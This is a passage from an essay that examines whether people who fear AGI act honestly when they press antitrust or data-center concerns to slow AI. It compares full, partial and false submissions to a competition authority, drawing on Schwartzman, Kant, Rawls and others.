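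A coalition behind a data center moratorium needs to have this conversation even earlier. If legislators drop the limits on dangerous models, as Leicht expects, but offer cheaper electricity, many residents will want to accept. People who fear AGI should tell residents beforehand whether they would still support the legislation in that case.

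## Whether it is honest to press one concern for the sake of another

It is prudent for people who fear AGI to tell their allies early where their aims differ, but they may also owe that openness to their allies and to the officials they write to. How much they owe depends on what they say, what they leave out, and who relies on their statements.

### Three versions of one submission

Someone who fears AGI could send a competition authority any of three submissions about a merger of two AI laboratories:

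- In a full submission, the author argues that the merged company can raise prices and shut out smaller rivals. The author adds that they also fear extinction from AGI and hope that separating the laboratories will delay it.
- In a partial submission, the author makes the same argument about prices and rivals, believes it, and does not mention AGI.
- In a false submission, the author makes the same argument without believing it. They actually expect the merged company to face plenty of competition and to charge its customers less.

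The partial and false submissions could be word-for-word identical. But the person making the false one is lying, because they assert something they believe to be untrue so that the authority will believe it. It would still be a lie if the authority investigated and found that prices really were about to rise.

People can also mislead others without saying anything untrue. Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) retells a story about St. Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them. Withholding information is milder because it doesn't give anyone a false belief. For example, someone who leaves their religion out of a letter about potholes withholds it but misleads nobody.

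A partial submission, which leaves out the author's fear of AGI, can easily become misleading. Suppose an official phones to ask whether the author has any other interest in the case, and the author replies that they sometimes buy software from a rival company. That may be true, but it misleads the official in the same way that Athanasius's answer misled his pursuers.

Schwartzman, a legal scholar, asked how much of their reasoning judges have to reveal. In one example, a judge thinks either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers one, but two colleagues accept only the other, so the judge writes a unanimous opinion based on the reason they all accept. Schwartzman considers this judge sincere, because the judge believes the stated reason and thinks it sufficient. The judge has no duty to reveal the other reason, though doing so might be admirable.

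Someone who writes a partial submission can use this defense only if they think the market-power argument is enough by itself. If they believe every fact in it but think a break-up would cost customers more than it saved them, they can honestly report the facts to the authority, but they can't honestly claim that those facts justify a break-up.

Judges owe people reasons because they use the state's power over them. The author only asks someone else to use that power, so the author's duty is presumably weaker. The author still has some duty, because a successful submission would help force a company to break up. Schwartzman also later applied the demand for sincerity to ordinary citizens, in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011).

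### Whether silence misleads officials

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe say that hiding beliefs is lying whenever it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the intention. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, under which an AI developer promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Many people endorsed these policies in public and said much less about stopping all AGI progress, though they privately thought it should stop. Others then told Leahy and Gabe that theirs was a minority view even among people who worked on AI safety.

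One reader objected that most people would call this misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that it is not obviously as bad as an ordinary lie. The reader also denied that campaigning for a second-best policy is dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as they do not misrepresent their preference.

The reader is right about how people use the word, but the harm that Leahy and Gabe describe does not depend on that usage. A single letter about prices does not mislead officials about its author's view of extinction. But if 200 people who fear extinction all write only about prices, together they may mislead officials into thinking that hardly any informed person fears it, even though each has only withheld a concern. The next person who mentions extinction will then seem eccentric.

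The comparison with the minimum wage also works less well when someone presses one concern for the sake of another. A $15 minimum is an obvious step toward $20, so a listener can guess that the campaigner might want more, but few officials would guess that someone who complains about a merger wants to delay AGI.

The reader who suspected that Hillebrandt's real aim was to weaken Google DeepMind thought it "perfectly fine" to argue for a break-up on those grounds, but wanted supporters to say so explicitly.

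If the reader's suspicion was right, the author left out both the hope that separating two laboratories would slow their research and the prediction that it would. The authority would want to know about that prediction because it counts slower innovation as a harm. An author who assures the authority that a break-up will speed up innovation while expecting the opposite is lying. An author who discusses only prices is leaving out something that the authority would count against the request.

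Breakey (2023) discusses a similar case in which Anna and Bob are debating abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her strong pro-choice position, but she avoids mentioning them because she thinks his doubts would be mistaken. Someone who makes a partial submission might likewise think that officials are wrong to object to slower AI research. Breakey urges care when people in an argument have conflicting expectations of one another's roles. In a merger review, officials expect a company's lawyers to present one side and know to look for the other, but they may take a letter from a university researcher as an impartial assessment.

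Hillebrandt had not decided whether a break-up would make AI safer, so the reader may have been wrong to suspect a hidden aim. Even so, with a sentence about the post's aims, readers would have known which predictions to check.

### Using allies without their knowledge

Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to treat other people merely as a means to one's own ends. The wrong lies in using someone in a way they have had no chance to refuse. A passenger can use a bus driver to get to work without wronging the driver, who knows what the passenger wants and has agreed to provide it.

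Suppose a donor who fears AGI pays an antimonopoly group to hire two lawyers for the merger case, and says only that competition matters. The group's director thinks AGI is a myth companies spread to attract investors, and would refuse the money if she knew the donor's real reason. By hiding it, the donor takes that decision away from her. If the donor explains and she accepts anyway, they are using each other equally.

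The donor might also drop the group once their aims diverge. That is not wrong in itself, since nobody has to fund a group forever, but it is wrong if the donor let the group expect lasting support and the group relied on it, for example by turning down another grant.

Someone who advises allies owes them more than a donor does. Suppose residents fighting a data center ask their organizer whether to accept the developer's offer of $5 million a year for the town. An organizer who wants to delay AGI has a reason to recommend refusing even a good offer, but the residents will assume the advice is about what is best for the town. Even if everything the organizer tells them is true, they don't know about this conflict of interest, like investors whose financial adviser hasn't mentioned a commission.

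### Damage to judgment

Borrowing arguments may also harm the borrower. A reviewer of Grace's essay on slowing AI called it one of the most important posts of 2022, but disliked how some people had since tried to slow AI. The reviewer believes technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs a very strong reason. The arguments winning support were about job loss, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romantic relationships. The reviewer thinks anyone who accepts these as reasons to stop AI would also have to oppose a huge share of other technologies. The printing press, for example, put scribes out of work and helped spread false rumors.

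The reviewer still thought an alliance with people who have these concerns was probably a good idea, but warned that people find it hard to keep their allies' beliefs separate from their own, and admitted to feeling this pressure. This is one person's impression, but plausible, because someone who repeats an argument every day for its effect on others has little reason to look for its flaws.

An argument against a merger avoids the first of these problems because it concerns who controls a technology, not the technology itself, and many antimonopoly campaigners want more innovation. But the pressure to believe one's allies remains. After two years of arguing that competition makes companies behave better, someone might come to believe that it also makes AI laboratories more careful, although Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race suggests that it usually makes them less careful.

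The blogger Masley is known for correcting misconceptions about data centers' effects on the environment, but is also very worried about advanced AI. Many people ask why Masley does not go along with the misconceptions for the sake of AI safety. Masley tentatively answers that the backlash against data centers could at best get more people to think seriously about AI, and is unlikely to make AI safer on its own. Going along with a claim about water use that one knows to be wrong would be like sending a submission that one knows to be false.

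### Whether motives matter if the complaint is true

A complainant's motive does not affect whether the complaint is true. A competition authority can check the complaint by examining market shares, demanding contracts and interviewing customers. The legal philosopher Martin Golding, whom Schwartzman quotes, similarly said that whether a judge's decision is justified depends on how well the judge reasons, not on whether the judge sincerely holds the reasons given. Schwartzman replies that sincerity still helps, because people are more likely to give good reasons when they believe them.

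Chrisman (2022), in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, doubts that insincerity is the main problem with political debate. It also matters whether speakers take responsibility for their claims, by defending them when others disagree or revising them when they can't defend them. Someone who answers every challenge with "it's just my opinion" can be sincere without taking this responsibility.

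The authority can judge an author without knowing their motives, by how they respond when a concern is addressed. Suppose the merged company signs contracts that hold its prices down for ten years. A responsible author would withdraw the argument about prices, while one who only wants delay may switch to a complaint about data, and then to one about researchers' salaries, without conceding that the case has become weaker.

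An author's motives matter more when officials have to trust a claim they cannot check, such as an account of a conversation with a former employee. They also matter when officials count complaints, because letters that one donor arranged are weak evidence that a problem is widespread, even if every letter is accurate.

Opponents already accuse AI's critics of faking independent agreement. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter amuse, describes a network of effective altruist funders as "one voice speaking through three microphones". The newsletter admits that its suspicions about the campaign against data centers rest more on motive than on proof.

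### Mixed motives in politics

Few people in politics act from a single motive. A legislator may support cheaper medicine because patients need it and because it wins votes, and the second motive does not make that support dishonest. Schneier acknowledges mixed motives among opponents of data centers and suggests that, for some, this opposition may feel like the only tangible way to register their concern.

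The political theorist Judith Shklar called hypocrisy "one of the few vices to bolster liberal democracy". Neblo (2014) quotes this remark in *Motive Matters* to dispute the view behind it, that people's private beliefs don't matter because having to justify policies in public filters out the bad ones. Neblo answers that on almost any national issue, people can find a respectable argument for what they already wanted. Someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people can cite objections that reasonable people hold. If everyone does this, the need to give public reasons no longer restrains anybody.

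Neblo compares insincere people to tax cheats. They benefit when others have to give reasons that everyone can weigh, but they exempt themselves. To prevent this, Neblo proposes a demanding test. People should set aside their private convictions, ask what they would conclude from the public reasons alone, and support that conclusion even if it differs from their own. Under this test, an author who would leave the merger alone if AGI were harmless should not ask the authority to undo it on competition grounds.

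This test leaves much room for mixed motives. An author may choose to write about one merger out of a hundred because of AGI and still believe that the merger is bad for customers. Neblo is also concerned with private convictions, such as religious doctrines, that other citizens cannot reasonably be expected to share. The fear of extinction from AGI is different because it rests largely on claims about technology that anyone can examine, so Neblo's argument gives the author no reason to hide it. The reasons for hiding it are that it carries no weight in competition law and that officials might think less of the author.

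### Whether the stakes excuse silence

Suppose a false submission reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 8,000 lives on average, and many people would tell a lie to save that many.

But the same calculation would excuse almost any lie by anyone who thought the stakes were high enough. Someone who believed that faster AI would cure cancer sooner could lie to the same authority to get the opposite decision. The calculation also depends on the lie reducing the risk, but undoing a merger could increase the risk by adding a competitor. Leahy and Gabe think people should be honest even when honesty seems to make extinction more likely, because lies have more unintended consequences than the liar expects and make lying more acceptable to others. Schwartzman allows judges to exceed their authority in extraordinary cases,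 but considers the exception very narrow.

Silence is easier to excuse than a lie. An official who fears AGI may reasonably say nothing about it in a meeting about cloud contracts. As a general policy, though, silence makes sense only if speaking openly would do serious damage, and there is some evidence that it does not. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risks and binding regulation. Some people had advised the group to focus on "current issues" instead. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more receptive than average, and supporting a campaign is a smaller commitment than voting for a law, but talk of extinction clearly did not stop many of them from engaging.

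In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares argues that listeners treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. On this account, people who stay silent because the subject seems disreputable help keep it disreputable.

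### Arguing from other people's premises

An author who does not believe the market-power argument can still use it honestly, in a way the political philosopher John Rawls described in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Rawls was writing about how citizens of different faiths can justify laws to one another. One method he discussed was "conjecture", which means arguing from what one takes to be someone else's beliefs. For instance, an atheist might try to show a Christian that Christianity supports religious toleration. Rawls insisted that people who argue this way explain their intentions openly and say that they do not hold the premises themselves. Schwartzman has since defended conjecture against the objection that it is insincere.

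The author could therefore tell the authority: "I doubt this merger will hurt customers. But your own guidelines presume harm when two of the few companies in a field merge, and I oppose the merger because I fear AGI." The authority may not give this odd submission much weight, but the submission is honest because it leaves officials with no false belief about what the author thinks. In *Public Reason*, Carey likewise argues that the standard for public argument should be honesty rather than sincerity.

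Rawls also allowed people to bring their deepest convictions into political debate at any time, as long as they eventually gave reasons other citizens could share. The abolitionists and the civil rights movement emphasized the religious roots of their views but also appealed to constitutional values such as equality. A full submission has the same structure, because the author can mention extinction and still give the authority an argument it can use.

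### Stating the plan in public

Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would defeat itself once the principle behind it became public. Schwartzman gives the example of a judge who decides every criminal case against the defendant. If the judge announced this policy, resistance would make it impossible to continue.

Someone who makes a false submission tells the authority things they do not believe, in the hope of delaying AGI. This plan would fail if the authority knew about it, because the authority would stop trusting the author. Someone who makes a partial submission has the same hope but tells the authority true things about market power. This plan could survive being disclosed, because the authority can check the facts. The lawsuits over the northern spotted owl survived a campaigner's public admission that the owl was a surrogate for the forest.

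Schwartzman points out that it is hard to say how much opposition should count as defeating a plan. People who hid refugees from a secret police force could not have announced it, but they did nothing wrong. The merged company's lawyers would also oppose the author's plan whether or not it was honest. A better question is whether the people whose trust the author needs, such as officials and allies, would still cooperate if they knew. Even then, Kant recognized that passing the test is not enough to make an action right.

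A plan could survive publicity even if its author has never made it public. Schwartzman wants judges to publish their real reasons, partly because nobody can correct a reason they have not seen. This matters here because the belief that undoing a merger will delay AGI is one of the most doubtful in the argument. If the author stated that belief publicly, others could challenge it before the authority acted.

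### Which forms of the strategy pass

| What the person does | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| States both motives to the authority | Passes | Officials can weigh the argument and the author's expectations |
| States only the market-power argument, and thinks it sufficient | Disputed | The argument is sincere, but officials do not learn what the author expects to happen to research |
| Says that facts about the market justify a break-up, but does not think they do | Fails | The author does not believe the conclusion |
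| Gives an argument they do not believe as their own | Fails | It is a lie, even if the argument turns out to be right |
| Says openly that they are arguing from the authority's premises | Passes | Nobody gets a false idea of what the author believes |
| Funds an antimonopoly group and explains why | Passes | The group can refuse |
| Funds a group that would refuse if it knew why | Fails | The plan depends on keeping the group ignorant |

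Defenders of the disputed partial submission can cite Schwartzman's judge, who gives one sufficient reason and has no duty to give the others. But the judge's unstated reasons support the same decision, whereas the author is silent about hoping for something the authority wants to avoid. That makes the partial submission harder to defend than the judge's opinion, especially if the author discusses innovation at all.

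The author could settle most of the dispute by adding one sentence: "I also fear the development of AGI, and I hope that separating these laboratories would slow it." The authority could not treat that fear as a reason for a break-up, and it might treat slower research as a reason against one. If the author thinks the added sentence would defeat the case, then the case depends on officials not knowing what the author expects, and the partial submission also fails the publicity test.
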